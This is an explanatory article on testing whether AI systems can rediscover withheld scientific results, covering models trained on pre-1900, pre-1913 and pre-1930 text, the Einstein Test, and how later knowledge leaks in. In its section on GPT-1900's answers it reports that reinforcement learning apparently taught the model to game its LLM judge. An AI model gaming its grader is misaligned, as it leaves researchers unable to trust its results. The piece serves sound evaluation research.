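# Testing AI scientific discovery by withholding known concepts from training

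## What it means to test discovery by hiding the answer

A withholding test checks whether an AI system can make discoveries. Researchers hide a known result, such as a law of physics, an algorithm or a theorem, from the system and see whether the system finds it. The hidden result is the target, and finding it is a rediscovery because people already knew it. Researchers have run such tests on language models trained only on old text, programs that receive only tables of measurements, and systems that explore mathematics from a few axioms. The results bear on how much research people could hand over to AI systems, including automated alignment research, in which AI systems work on making AI systems behave as intended.

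Testers have to hide the answer because of how developers build large language models. Such a model writes by calculating, one word at a time, which word is most likely to come next (Popular Science, *This AI thinks it's the 1800s*). More precisely, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, the developer runs the model over an enormous body of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, until it predicts the next token well. In post-training, which is shorter, the developer trains the model on example conversations and graded answers so that it answers questions rather than just continuing text. The training data is supposed to contain no text from after a date called the model's knowledge cutoff.

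The training text of a leading model contains much of what people have published, including textbook accounts of nearly every famous discovery. If asked to derive special relativity, such a model may well produce a correct derivation. It could have done so by reasoning or by recall, which means reproducing the answer from its training data without making real use of the evidence it was given. The written answer can look identical either way. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in the social sciences, where a model that seems to predict historical events may have memorised what happened. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) provides some direct evidence of recall. In its experiments, a model picked the right one of two rival explanations in 87% of trials when it could see the names involved, but did no better than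 chance when the experimenters disguised them.

### The parts of a withholding test

Every withholding test has a target, a barrier that hides it, the knowledge and evidence the system keeps, a question, and a rule for success. Kepler's third law is simple enough to illustrate all five.

The target is the law Johannes Kepler published in 1619, that the square of a planet's orbital period is proportional to the cube of its average distance from the Sun. If x is that distance in multiples of the Earth's and y is the period in years, the law is y² = x³, or y = x^1.5.

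| Planet | x | y | x³ | y² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury | 0.387 | 0.241 | 0.058 | 0.058 |
| Venus | 0.723 | 0.615 | 0.378 | 0.378 |
| Earth | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Mars | 1.524 | 1.881 | 3.540 | 3.538 |
| Jupiter | 5.203 | 11.86 | 140.9 | 140.7 |
| Saturn | 9.537 | 29.45 | 867.4 | 867.3 |

A symbolic regression program searches for a short formula that fits a table of measurements. It receives only the x and y columns and has never processed any astronomy text, so the answer is hidden from it. A language model given the same columns may connect them with Kepler even without the planets' names, because 1.524 and 1.881 are the figures for Mars in many textbooks. This is leakage, which means any route by which the target, or knowledge that gives it away, reaches the system. The designer could remove the familiar numbers by multiplying each column by an arbitrary constant, but the exponent of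 1.5 would remain, and a model trained on a lot of physics text might try it early.

The regression program keeps six rows of data and, less obviously, the operations the designer allows in a formula. The search is short if those operations include powers, but with only addition and multiplication the program cannot write y = x^1.5.

Asking a model to "find a formula that gives y from x" gives it a good deal of help. Kepler had been looking for a link between the planets' distances and their motions since the 1590s, without knowing whether a simple one existed, and he could have compared many other quantities. The test's designer knows Kepler's result and so supplies only the two relevant columns of data. This hindsight in the task can provide much of a discovery even when the answer has been completely withheld from training.

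The designer must also decide what counts as success. A close fit to the six rows is not enough, because a fifth-degree polynomial can pass through all six points exactly. That polynomial gives Uranus, which astronomers discovered in 1781, an orbital period of minus several hundred years. Kepler's formula gives 84.1 years, and the true figure is about 84.0. So the designer might test the system on a planet it has not seen, or require the exact formula. The designer also has to decide how many attempts to allow, and whether to report the best attempt or the recovery rate, the share of attempts that reach the target.

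Grading is harder when the answer is a paragraph of physics, so many experimenters use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's answers. Luo and colleagues, for example, had one of Google's Gemini models mark whether their historical models' answers showed knowledge of particular events. Using a judge to grade a discovery is riskier because the judge's training data contains the withheld concept. It may give credit for a vague phrase that looks like an insight only to someone who already knows the concept.

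### Ways to build the barrier

Researchers have tried at least six.

- Cut the training text by date, which means training a model from scratch only on text from before a chosen year; the result is a dated model, or, in the phrase of Owain Evans, in *Vintage Large Language Models*, a "vintage" one.
- Make a finished model lose one specific piece of knowledge through further training, a process called unlearning.
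- Remove the names, as Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, in *AInstein*, did when they rewrote landmark results as puzzles without the field's own vocabulary.
- Give the system only data, as in the Kepler example.
- Change the laws, by building an invented world: a simulation whose rules no text states, like the hidden simulators that the British research agency ARIA (2026) sets its AI agents to work out.
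- Start from axioms, and see which concepts and theorems a program reaches from a few assumptions.

A date cutoff removes the target from the training data along with every later textbook, popular account and passing allusion, including hints the designer would never have thought to look for. It also removes most of the text that makes a modern model competent. Renaming preserves the model's ability, but the answer also remains somewhere in its parameters, so the test is valid only if the model doesn't recognise the puzzle.

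### The 1911 test and the Einstein Test

The best-known proposal is to train an AI system only on what people knew by 1911 and see whether it arrives at general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, as Einstein did in 1915. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed this at the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, as Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reported. He offered it as a test for artificial general intelligence, by which he means a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. An earlier version, in a 2025 TIME profile, gives no cutoff date and tests whether a system could come up with general relativity from only the information Einstein had.

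The cutoff year determines how much the system has to discover for itself. By 1911 special relativity was six years old, and Hermann Minkowski had recast it as a geometry of four-dimensional spacetime. Einstein had already argued that, locally, gravity and acceleration have the same effects. Mathematicians had worked out the calculus of curved spaces, and astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit was shifting slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. A system with a 1911 cutoff would therefore have most of the ingredients but would have to recognize that they belong together. With a 1904 cutoff, it would also have to discover special relativity. Hassabis's short version doesn't specify what the system would be asked or what would count as success, and the Kepler example suggests that either could reveal much of the answer. For example, the question "Might gravity be the curvature of spacetime?"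 would reveal all of it.

In May 2026, the computer scientist David Harel and four co-authors published a fuller protocol, the Einstein Test, in *Communications of the ACM*, a computing magazine. The developers of a candidate system first submit its architecture and training procedure to a testing team. A committee of experts then picks a historical breakthrough, without telling the developers in advance which one, and assembles all the knowledge available before it and none from after. The system may train on this material and consult it during the test, and the testers must ensure the system has no other source of knowledge.

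Next, the testing team tells the system which problems scientists of the period were facing. Harel and co-authors warn against pointing to facts whose importance became clear only later. Their own example shows how hard this is to avoid. For special relativity, they suggest challenging the system to explain either the behaviour of light or time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. But nobody had measured time dilation before 1905. The theory predicts it, so a system told about it at the start has received part of the answer.

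The most original feature is a group of experts who act as the system's research assistants. The system can request an experiment, and the experts supply the data if scientists of the time had the result or could have got it. If the experiment was beyond the apparatus of the day, the experts tell the system, which may then design its own approach for them to have carried out. The system therefore chooses some of the evidence, which leaves less of the choice to the designer, who knows the answer. In the Kepler example, the program would have had to request the column of distances.

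The run ends when the system says it has finished, insists on a wrong answer or gives up. The system passes if its solution is formally equivalent to the historical one, or better. In a prospective version of the test, a system, ideally one that has passed the historical test, receives everything known today and has to produce a new breakthrough in a given field. Harel and co-authors deliberately leave the practical details to others, including the time limit, the choice of experts, how to establish equivalence, and how many breakthroughs a system must reproduce to pass. They also concede that keeping later knowledge out of the dataset would be a significant challenge.

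Others had suggested much the same test a year earlier. Thomas Wolf, in *The Einstein AI model* (2025), proposed testing a model on a recent discovery that it should not yet know about, to see whether it starts to ask the right questions. He said this is difficult because most models train on virtually all existing knowledge. Bilder (2025), in *AI Like It's 1930*, wanted a model with a 1930 cutoff and a ban on prompts containing any later term or idea, so that users could not leak newer knowledge to the model. People still disagree about whether passing such a test would show invention, and Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can’t jump*, doubts that current language models can make Einstein's leap at all. At least one researcher has already tried a small version of the test, with a model trained on text from before 1900.

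### Why nobody can run the 1911 test on a frontier model

The versions so far are small because there is too little digitised old text to train a large model well. The developer of *GPT-1905*, whose cutoff falls just before special relativity, had about 40 billion tokens of English books and newspapers. Luo and colleagues gathered 54 billion from the years 1700 to 1913, almost 98% of it from Harvard Library's digitised books. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports 260 billion for a later cutoff, the end of 1930. Text is far easier to get for recent cutoffs. *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* draws on a trillion tokens of dated web text for cutoffs between 2013 and 2024, and Meta used about 15 trillion tokens, nearly 300 times the 1913 collection, for Llama 3, a family of models from 2024.

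Developers can train on a small collection more than once, but repetition adds no new physics. Luo and colleagues made about 2.6 passes over theirs, for a total of 140 billion training tokens. Scanning more historical text would help more. Levine and colleagues estimate that they could collect well over a trillion tokens of it, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. Even on this optimistic estimate, the model would be several generations behind the present frontier. Their project also has a 1930 cutoff, and a collection that had to stop at 1911 would be smaller.

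Old text is also lower in quality per token, because nearly all of it comes from scanned pages and the software that transcribes them makes mistakes. In controlled experiments, Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computing, a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions reached only 30% of the performance of a model trained on human transcriptions of the same works. Simple automatic clean-up raised that to about 70%. Newer AI transcription tools are more accurate, but they sometimes insert modern facts into the old pages, which can reveal the knowledge the test is meant to withhold.

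The training collection may also lack texts that the original discoverers used. Papers from the Royal Society make up 70 million of the 54 billion tokens that Luo and colleagues used, or 0.13%, although the library books include some science too. Both their collection and that of Levine and colleagues are wholly or mainly in English. Einstein and Minkowski wrote in German, and the standard account of the calculus that general relativity needs was in French. A model trained on English books up to 1911 could have seen nothing from after its cutoff and still lack much of the work available to Einstein.

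Test scores reported by Luo and colleagues show the effect on ability. On the harder part of a set of school science questions, where guessing would earn about 25%, their 1913 model got 27.9%. Qwen3-4B, a modern model with little more than half as many parameters, got 51.6%. Some of that gap arises because some questions assume later knowledge. When Levine and colleagues removed such questions from a separate comparison, the gap between their 1930 model and a modern model of the same design roughly halved. Even so, a model that struggles with school science is not a serious candidate for discovering general relativity. If it fails the 1911 test, nobody can tell whether language models in general cannot make the discovery or whether this one never learned enough physics to attempt it. A success would be much more informative, provided that no later knowledge had leaked into the training data.

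## A model trained on text before 1900, asked about quantum theory and relativity

Michael Hla, an independent AI researcher, ran a small version of this test, described in *Machina Mirabilis* (April 2026). He trained a language model, GPT-1900, on English text from before 1900. He then gave it observations and thought experiments that had led physicists beyond nineteenth-century theory, to see whether it could arrive at the idea of the quantum, special relativity and general relativity. The model mostly failed, but a few of its answers came close enough to attract attention. It is hard to know how much these answers reflect the model's own ability, because modern AI systems helped to train and grade it and the questions gave away part of the answers.

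### The model and its training text

GPT-1900 has 3.3 billion parameters, and Hla trained it on about 22 billion tokens of digitised books and American newspapers. Some of the text is in poor condition. In one newspaper item from 1868, for example, "satisfied" has become "satihed".

Hla used keyword filters to keep out later material. They discarded any document that named Einstein or contained an unmistakably later term such as "photon", "spacetime" or "transistor". They also removed documents with five or more references to years after 1900, and documents in which three or more ambiguous terms, such as "quantum", "nuclear" and "radiation", occurred together. The filters may have removed some genuine pre-1900 physics, because "quantum" (in the sense of an amount) and "radiation" were ordinary words in the 1890s. They would also miss a sentence saying that light arrives in separate parcels,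 because it contains none of the filtered terms.

Hla then continued the training on about 290 million tokens of old physics, or some 2,900 books at 100,000 tokens each. These texts may not all predate 1900, because the model description *GPT-1900 Instruct v3 (Safe)* describes them as pre-1905. Max Planck introduced the quantum in December 1900, so a collection that ran to 1905 could contain the answer to the black-body question, and a filter for Einstein's name wouldn't catch it. Hla also trained a stricter version with five passes over physics texts that all date from before 1900. *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, which he published under the username mhla, documents this version. Only the stricter version gives a proper withholding test for black-body radiation.

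On a general benchmark, the model trained on pre-1900 text scored 0.140, against 0.260 for a model trained on modern web text. The cutoff accounts for only part of such differences, because the amount and quality of the training text also matter. Hla's *GPT-1905* had nearly twice as much text as GPT-1900, so any improvement could come from the extra text rather than the five extra years of history. Hla calls another of his models, *GPT-1964*, "mostly useless" because he overtrained it on newspapers and it just writes newspaper prose.

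### How modern models helped to train it

Hla had a modern language model write example conversations for the first stage of post-training. The version of his own model that he used as the basis for his physics models was trained on 32,489 question-and-answer pairs, after he filtered out strong opinions and political positions.

The next stage was reinforcement learning, which trains a model using scores for its own outputs. GPT-1900 received a description of evidence that conflicts with nineteenth-century physics and wrote an explanation. A second modern model, acting as an LLM judge, graded the explanation. The training program then adjusted GPT-1900's parameters to make highly graded explanations more likely, and repeated the process. *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, the description of one resulting model, lists the photoelectric effect, black-body radiation and radioactive decay as the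 kinds of evidence used.

Both stages can let modern ideas into the model. Example conversations written by a modern model reflect modern ideas about which questions are interesting and what a good explanation looks like. Luo and colleagues argue that removing explicit later facts leaves this influence in the language itself. For their own 1913 model, they took every example answer from old documents. An answer could contain only words from its source passage, plus a short list of function words such as "the" and "this", and a program rejected answers that broke this rule. A modern model wrote the questions for the first 1,000 examples, and people checked them. A version of the historical model wrote the questions for a further 287,860 examples. The stricter method seems to have reduced answer quality only slightly, since a judge preferred the resulting answers to GPT-1900's in 42% to 46.5%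 of comparisons.

Grading is a more direct route. The judge already knows quantum theory, and it can pass the theory on gradually by scoring answers higher when they come closer to it. Suppose the model at first writes that energy comes in separate portions in one answer out of 500, by accident, and each training step raises the odds of this by 2%. After the 385 steps of the v6 run, it would write this in about 80% of its answers. The 1-in-500 and 2% figures are invented, but reinforcement learning does work by making rewarded answers more common. A date filter would not prevent this, because no text about quanta would have entered the training data.

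The v6 model scored 0.58 on its physics evaluation. Hla kept the version from step 385 because the score peaked there, but choosing a peak usually overstates a model's ability, since part of any peak is luck. He also had many versions to choose from, as the models listed under mhla include at least a dozen post-trained variants of GPT-1900 from February and March 2026. The v6 description names a later version, v11, as the best performer.

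### The black-body question

A closed oven with a small hole is close to what physicists call a black body, and the light from the hole depends only on the oven's temperature. The radiation inside can vibrate in many patterns, or modes, each with its own frequency ν. The number of modes in a narrow band of frequencies grows as ν². In classical physics, every mode has the same average energy, kT, where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant. Because there is no highest frequency, the total energy would be infinite.

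Planck's rule gives each mode an average energy of hν/(exp(hν/kT) − 1), where h is a new constant of nature. The table compares the two rules and lists wavelengths for an oven at 1,500 kelvin.

| hν/kT | Wavelength | Classical energy per mode | Planck's energy per mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 96 micrometres | kT | 0.95 kT |
| 1 | 9.6 micrometres | kT | 0.58 kT |
| 10 | 0.96 micrometres | kT | 0.0005 kT |

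At long wavelengths the two rules differ by only 5%. At 0.96 micrometres, a little beyond the red end of the visible spectrum, the classical rule gives about 2,200 times too much energy.

The derivation is short. Suppose a mode can hold energy only in whole portions of size ε, so that its energy is 0, ε, 2ε and so on. By the statistics that Ludwig Boltzmann had worked out in the 1870s, the probability of holding n portions is proportional to exp(−nε/kT). Averaging over all values of n means summing a geometric series, and the result is

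average energy = ε/(exp(ε/kT) − 1).

If ε is much smaller than kT, the average energy is almost exactly kT, the classical answer. If ε is ten times kT, only about one mode in 22,000 holds any energy, and the average is nearly zero.

In 1893 Wilhelm Wien showed that black-body spectra at different temperatures must have the same shape once their frequencies are divided by temperature. The formula above satisfies this only if the size of each portion, ε, is proportional to the frequency, ν. So ε = hν, and measured spectra determine the value of h.

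Someone in 1899 could have done all of this mathematics. In October 1900, however, Planck first found a formula that fitted the latest measurements and then looked for a way to justify it. Nobody had told him to look for a wrong assumption in classical physics.

Hla gives the model a list of the classical assumptions and asks which one fails. This clearly builds hindsight into the task, because it reveals to the model that one of them is wrong. If the list includes the assumption that energy varies continuously, the model can get the central idea of quantum theory by picking that item and denying it. With five items, a blind guess would be right a fifth of the time.

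The grading required much less than a derivation. The judge read a written explanation, so an answer could earn credit for identifying the faulty assumption without giving a formula. But saying that energy comes in portions doesn't solve the problem by itself. The portions must grow with frequency, because if they were the same size at every frequency, every mode would again have the same average energy and the total would still be infinite. A stricter test could require the model to calculate a mode's average energy at two different frequencies, then compare the ratio with Planck's.

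### The other three questions

The photoelectric prompt has the same form. Light falling on a metal can knock out electrons. Brighter light releases more electrons, but the greatest energy an electron can have depends on the light's frequency. If light were simply a wave, brighter light should throw electrons out with more energy. Einstein explained this in 1905 by proposing that light delivers its energy in quanta of hν. One electron absorbs one quantum and uses a fixed amount W to escape, which leaves it with at most hν − W. For sodium, W is about 2.3 electronvolts. A quantum of violet light at 400 nanometres carries 3.1 electronvolts, which leaves at most 0.8. A quantum of orange light at 600 nanometres carries 2.1 electronvolts, so orange light releases no electrons however bright it is.

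In 1902, Philipp Lenard published the finding that brightness doesn't affect the electrons' energy, so a prompt that includes it gives the model evidence from after its cutoff. This is reasonable if the aim is to see how a model trained on pre-1900 text interprets later data, but it makes the discovery easier than it was in 1899.

Even with that evidence, a well-read physicist might have rejected light quanta. *From the Light Quantum to the Photon* (2026) points out that the photoelectric effect did not by itself establish the light quantum, because the wave theory still explained interference, diffraction and polarisation. All three were familiar in the nineteenth century. A model that rejects light quanta on those grounds may be reasoning quite well from what it has read, but a judge looking for the modern answer would mark it down.

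Text from before 1900 already contains much of what a good answer about special relativity would include. In 1887 Albert Michelson and Edward Morley failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the medium that was supposed to carry light. George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz then proposed that moving objects shrink by just enough to hide the effect. GPT-1900 could repeat this proposal, with the correct formula, and its answer would sound like Einstein's while still assuming that the ether exists. In 1905 Einstein added the claims that the laws of physics are the same for all observers in steady motion, and that such observers can disagree about whether two events happen at the same time. A grader would have to look for those claims specifically.

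For general relativity, Hla gave the model Einstein's elevator thought experiment, according to 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a Chinese newspaper report based on a feature in *Nature*. Someone in a closed elevator accelerating through empty space feels pressed to the floor, just as they would if the elevator were standing on Earth. A beam of light crossing the accelerating elevator would appear to curve downward, so if the two situations are equivalent, gravity must bend light too. Einstein had the underlying idea in 1907 and needed another eight years to find the equations.

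The elevator thought experiment is a very large hint. Zahavy divides a discovery like Einstein's into a jump from experience to new axioms and the deduction of consequences from those axioms. He thinks a modern language model could plausibly do the deduction, and that the jump is the hard part. A model that starts with the elevator has already been given much of the jump and only has to work out what follows, so even a full success would be little evidence against Zahavy's claim.

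### What the model answered

GPT-1900 usually produced plausible-sounding physics that led to no useful results. Its most striking answer was about the photoelectric effect. According to 张, it suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which to a modern reader sounds close to light quanta.

But nineteenth-century physicists already had a theory of pulses. After the discovery of X-rays in 1895, George Stokes proposed that they were a rapid succession of independent pulses in the ether, and J. J. Thomson developed the idea. Stokes's pulses were short, irregular waves that spread out as they travelled, and the theory did not tie their energy to a frequency. Texts from the late 1890s discuss this theory, so GPT-1900 may have been applying an existing account of X-rays to ordinary light. That would still be a mildly interesting analogy, but to count as Einstein's idea, the answer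 would also have to say that a pulse carries energy in proportion to frequency and gives it all to one electron.

Hla concluded that the model occasionally hit on the right phrase, that the base model tended towards classical ideas, and that reinforcement learning had probably taught the model to game its judge by writing what earned high grades. The base model's tendency suggests that the old texts alone did not incline the model towards quantum ideas, and that the inclination came from the training stages that used modern models. This doesn't prove that modern knowledge leaked in, since a base model repeats what is common in its training text, and Planck also started out as a classical physicist. But it leaves little reason to credit the pre-1900 text with the better answers.

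A single good answer is also weak evidence without a recovery rate. If one answer in a hundred sounds right by chance, someone who reads 200 answers has an 87% chance of finding at least one that does.

It is also unclear how often such phrases would turn up anyway. *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models* (2026) describes a comparison of this kind, using a tiny model of 110 million parameters and astronomy texts that put the Earth at the centre of the universe. The model sometimes produced fragments about a moving Earth, but it did so more often when trained only on general text than after further training on the Earth-centred astronomy, so the fragments did not come from reasoning about that astronomy. An easy, similar check on GPT-1900 would be to ask it about sound or the tides and count how often it mentions independent pulses.

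### What a failure at this size can show

Hla thinks the model's size may explain its failure, whereas Zahavy's argument applies to language models of any size. GPT-1900 can't settle the disagreement, because both views predict that a model with 3.3 billion parameters will fail.

The model could also have failed for many ordinary reasons. It was trained on about seven tokens per parameter, while a common rule of thumb suggests about 20. The question and answer together must fit within 2,048 tokens, or around 1,500 words. The failure shows that pre-1900 text and this training recipe aren't enough at this scale, but few people would have expected them to be.

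Control questions would make a failure more informative. The testers could ask the model to solve problems that physicists had solved by 1899, with the original solutions removed from its training text. If it couldn't derive the classical value of kT from Boltzmann's statistics, the testers could conclude nothing about conceptual leaps from its failure to find Planck's rule. If it solved the classical problems well but never found Planck's rule, that would be some evidence for Zahavy's view. The testers could also ask models of several sizes the same questions, because the recovery rate should rise with size if Hla's explanation is right.

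Larger models do better at physics in general. *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution* (Kagan-Kans, 2026) describes a set of unpublished research problems that take leading physicists about a day each. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved nearly 90% of them. Recall of published solutions can't explain that result, so language models can do more than repeat physics they have read. But other physicists had already posed those problems and knew they had answers, and the model could draw on all of modern physics, whereas Planck and Einstein had to change the physics they started with.

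No one appears to have published a repeat of Hla's questions on a larger model with a pre-1900 cutoff. The larger models trained on historical text have later cutoffs. Luo and colleagues built a model with 7.24 billion parameters, but its 1913 cutoff comes after both the quantum and special relativity, which leaves only general relativity to find. Levine and colleagues mention Hassabis's question about general relativity, but their 13-billion-parameter model was trained on text up to the end of 1930, which could cover all four of Hla's subjects. That model has to be tested on later ideas, and they suggest inventions and discoveries from the 1930s and 1940s, such as the helicopter and Alan Turing's theory of computing machines.

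## A model that stops at 1930, and how later knowledge gets in

Talkie, the 1930 model that Levine and colleagues released in April 2026, has about four times as many parameters as GPT-1900 and nearly twelve times as much training text. The text comes from books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and court decisions. The cutoff is the end of 1930 because works published up to then are now in the public domain in the United States.

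Telling a modern model to answer as if the year were 1930 would be far cheaper, but Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) warn in *Time Machine Experiments* that this does not reliably remove later knowledge, especially when that knowledge bears on the question only indirectly. A model playing a physicist of 1930 might avoid every later term and still favour the theory that turned out to be right.

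### The modern twin

Talkie does worse than modern models on most standard tests, which could be because its training text is old or because the model is small. To separate these explanations, Levine and colleagues trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb, a large collection of cleaned-up web pages. The twin has the same architecture as talkie and was trained with the same amount of computing, so any consistent difference between the two should come from the training text. The developers offer the twin for controlled comparisons on their download page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*.

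The twin would be very useful in a discovery test. Suppose talkie cannot explain Alan Turing's 1936 theory of computing machines. If the twin, which was trained on web pages that discuss the theory, can't explain it either, the task is probably too hard for any model of this size, and talkie's failure is weak evidence about its ability to make discoveries. GPT-1900 had no such twin, so its failures are harder to interpret.

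However, the two collections of text differ in subject matter as well as date, and talkie's text is full of transcription errors. Yakura and colleagues note more generally that no available model differs from a historical one only in its cutoff. It could help to train a third model on modern text with the same kinds of errors added.

The transcription experiments showed that these errors greatly reduce how much a model learns. In one sample from *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*, the software turned "everything" into "everytliinff" and "Emerald City" into "Emerald Cit4". A reader can correct these, but a wrong exponent in an equation is harder to spot. Since the older software handles only the simplest page layouts well, the physics in talkie's training text may well have been damaged more than the fiction.

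### Three experiments with talkie

The first experiment measured how surprising later history is to the model. Levine and colleagues took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day" and calculated the probability that talkie gives to each one. They expressed the result in bits per byte:

surprise = −log₂(probability of the text) / (length of the text in bytes).

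Surprise rose after the 1930 cutoff, most sharply for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo and colleagues repeated the measurement on a different set of events and found that talkie averaged 1.138 bits per byte before its cutoff and 1.605 after it. A byte is roughly one letter, so the difference over a 100-letter description is about 47 bits. Talkie therefore gives a typical later description a probability roughly a hundred trillion times smaller than an earlier one of the same length.

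Levine and colleagues hope the measure will eventually show whether larger models anticipate the future better. But it combines surprise at an event with surprise at the vocabulary used to describe it. A sentence about a satellite launch is improbable to talkie partly because people in 1930 rarely wrote about artificial satellites. A true statement can also score as fairly unsurprising even though the model might never produce it unprompted.

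The second experiment tested whether a model with no knowledge of digital computers could learn to program from examples. Levine and colleagues used HumanEval, a set of short Python programming exercises, each with a description of what a function should do. They put randomly chosen Python functions in the prompt as examples, gave each model 100 attempts per exercise, and counted an exercise as solved if any attempt worked. They tested pairs of old-text and web-text models of several sizes.

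The old-text models did far worse than their web-trained counterparts, though they improved slowly and steadily with size. Their correct programs were all either one simple line or a small change to an example. In the best case, the prompt contained a function that encoded messages by shifting each letter five places along the alphabet, and talkie had to write the decoder. It copied the encoder and changed one plus sign to a minus. Levine and colleagues think this suggests an understanding of inverse functions. They may be right, but with 100 attempts, an occasional lucky edit would also produce a correct program.

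Later training can add knowledge that the cutoff excluded. In *talkie-1930-coder*, ricdomolm describes training talkie further on 100,000 records of AI agents doing software engineering. The resulting model fixed 4.48% of a standard set of real software faults (about 20 of 446), and the twin fixed 5.75% after the same training. Those scores are too low and too close to show much about the value of web text. The experiment also no longer tests withholding, because the added training contained the modern knowledge.

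In the third experiment, Levine and colleagues gave talkie and its twin standard tests of language understanding, numeracy and knowledge. Talkie came close to the twin on the first two but fell behind on knowledge. Removing anachronistic questions roughly halved the gap between the models. The researchers suspect that poor transcription and the different mix of subjects explain the rest.

The style of the questions may also matter. Luo and colleagues took a test in which a model picks the most likely ending to an everyday scene, kept the scenes that needed no modern knowledge, and had a modern model rewrite some of them in old-fashioned prose. Qwen3-4B, a modern model, fell from 66.2% to 54.0% after the rewriting, while Talkie rose from 51.2% to 52.3%, so the gap between the two models shrank from 15 points to less than 2. GPT-1900 gained nearly 4 points. A historical model's low score on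 a modern test can therefore understate its reasoning ability.

Talkie is much worse at writing an answer than at recognising one. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 866 questions based on texts from 1831 to 1930, and many of the questions ask for a missing sentence or phrase. Talkie gave the authentic answer a higher probability than the false ones on 39.5% of these fill-in questions, and its twin did so on 18.2%. When the models had to write the missing words, the conversational version of talkie scored 6.3 out of 100, against 93.0 for GPT-6 Astra. A discovery test that requires a written explanation could therefore miss an idea that talkie would have recognised. Testers could instead compare the probabilities it gives to a true theory and several false ones, but they would have to supply the true theory, so success would be much weaker evidence of discovery.

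None of these experiments tests scientific rediscovery. The first measures how well talkie predicts descriptions of events, the second supplies examples of what the model has to produce, and the third covers knowledge and skills that people already had. Levine and colleagues suggest targets for such a test, including the helicopter, Turing's theory, and xerography, the dry copying process that Chester Carlson patented in 1942. Carlson charged a plate, let light discharge the blank parts of the image, and dusted powder onto the charge that remained. Physicists had known since the 1870s that light makes selenium conduct electricity better, and since the 1770s that powder sticks to charged patterns on an insulator. Talkie's training text probably covers both facts, so a tester could ask the model for a way to copy a page without liquid chemicals and see whether it combines the two facts. Levine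 and colleagues don't report trying this.

Levine and colleagues had hoped to release a larger model, at the level of OpenAI's GPT-3 from 2020, in summer 2026. It does not seem to have appeared, so there are no results from it. In mid-September their project page still listed it as a plan, and the same month Yakura and colleagues still counted the 13-billion-parameter talkie among the largest historical models.

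### How later text gets into an old collection

Talkie has some knowledge from after 1930. Levine and colleagues published an exchange in which a user asked who was president of the United States in 1936 and what important laws he signed. The model named Franklin Roosevelt and listed a National Recovery Act, an Agricultural Adjustment Act and an Emergency Banking Act, all parts of the New Deal, his programme against the Depression. The names of the laws are strong evidence of leakage, because nobody could have guessed them in 1930. Roosevelt's name alone would be weak evidence, because he was already governor of New York and a plausible candidate. Leaked knowledge can still be inaccurate, and the model dated two of the laws to 1935 when both were from 1933.

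Levine and colleagues say that an earlier 7-billion-parameter version clearly contained information about Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal, and that the 13-billion-parameter version contains some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany. The details about Germany's division can only have come from text written near or after the war's end in 1945. Such text could also mention nuclear fission, which chemists discovered in 1938, or the first electronic computers. If talkie produced either idea, its developers would have to rule out leakage before calling it a discovery.

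A wrong date is the simplest way for later text to get in. He, Lv and colleagues (2025), in *Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models*, note that software can misread the date on a scanned document. Luo and colleagues found a subtler problem in TypewriterLM, their 1913 model. Library catalogues often date every volume of a journal or annual series to the year the series began, so later volumes pass a filter that relies on this date. Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's knowledge that Czechoslovakia became a republic in 1918 to *Mineral Resources of the United States*, a series that began in 1882. An earlier version described the Civil Rights Act of 1964, and the likely source was the journal of the House of Representatives, which the catalogue dated to 1789.

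This fault is particularly dangerous for tests of physics, because physicists publish in long-running journals. The Royal Society's *Philosophical Transactions* began in 1665, and its 1920 volume contains the eclipse measurements that supported general relativity. If a collection dated the whole journal to 1665, those measurements could enter the training data of a model with a 1911 cutoff.

Later knowledge can also get in through newer text attached to an old work. Publishers add introductions and footnotes to reprints, and a library may file the reprint under the original date. A reprint of James Clerk Maxwell's 1873 treatise on electricity might open with a preface explaining how relativity grew out of it. That preface would be worse than a stray newspaper page, because it would connect the old physics directly to the target. Libraries and scanning projects add text too. Luo and colleagues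 mention that a small model trained on London texts from 1800 to 1875 sometimes writes "Digitized by Google". The phrase is harmless, but it shows that modern text got through the filters.

AI transcription tools can insert modern facts because they guess smudged words from what they have learned, whereas older software would turn those words into nonsense. Levine and colleagues avoided such tools for talkie and are building their own transcription system for historical text. For now, they accept more transcription errors to reduce leakage of modern knowledge.

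Post-training is the last route by which later knowledge gets in, as it was for GPT-1900. Levine and colleagues took talkie's first example conversations from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, letter-writing guides and encyclopedias of the period. They then used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge its answers, and its average score for following instructions rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. Finally, they trained it on selected conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this inevitably introduced some modern behaviour, and the 7-billion-parameter version ended up writing in numbered lists, like a web article. A tester should therefore check the conversational version for leakage even if the base model has none.

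### How much leakage is too much

Even a very good filter can leave a lot of later text in a large collection. If 0.01% of talkie's 260 billion tokens came from after 1930, that would be 26 million tokens, or about 260 books of 100,000 tokens each. A filter that catches 99% of later text would leave about this share if later text made up 1% of the original collection.

A model usually has to be trained on a fact more than once before it can state it reliably, so one stray sentence may do no harm. But 26 million tokens make up about 170,000 paragraphs of 150 tokens, and if even one in a thousand discussed the target, the model would be trained on about 170 accounts of it. The amount of leaked text about the target is therefore more important than the total amount.

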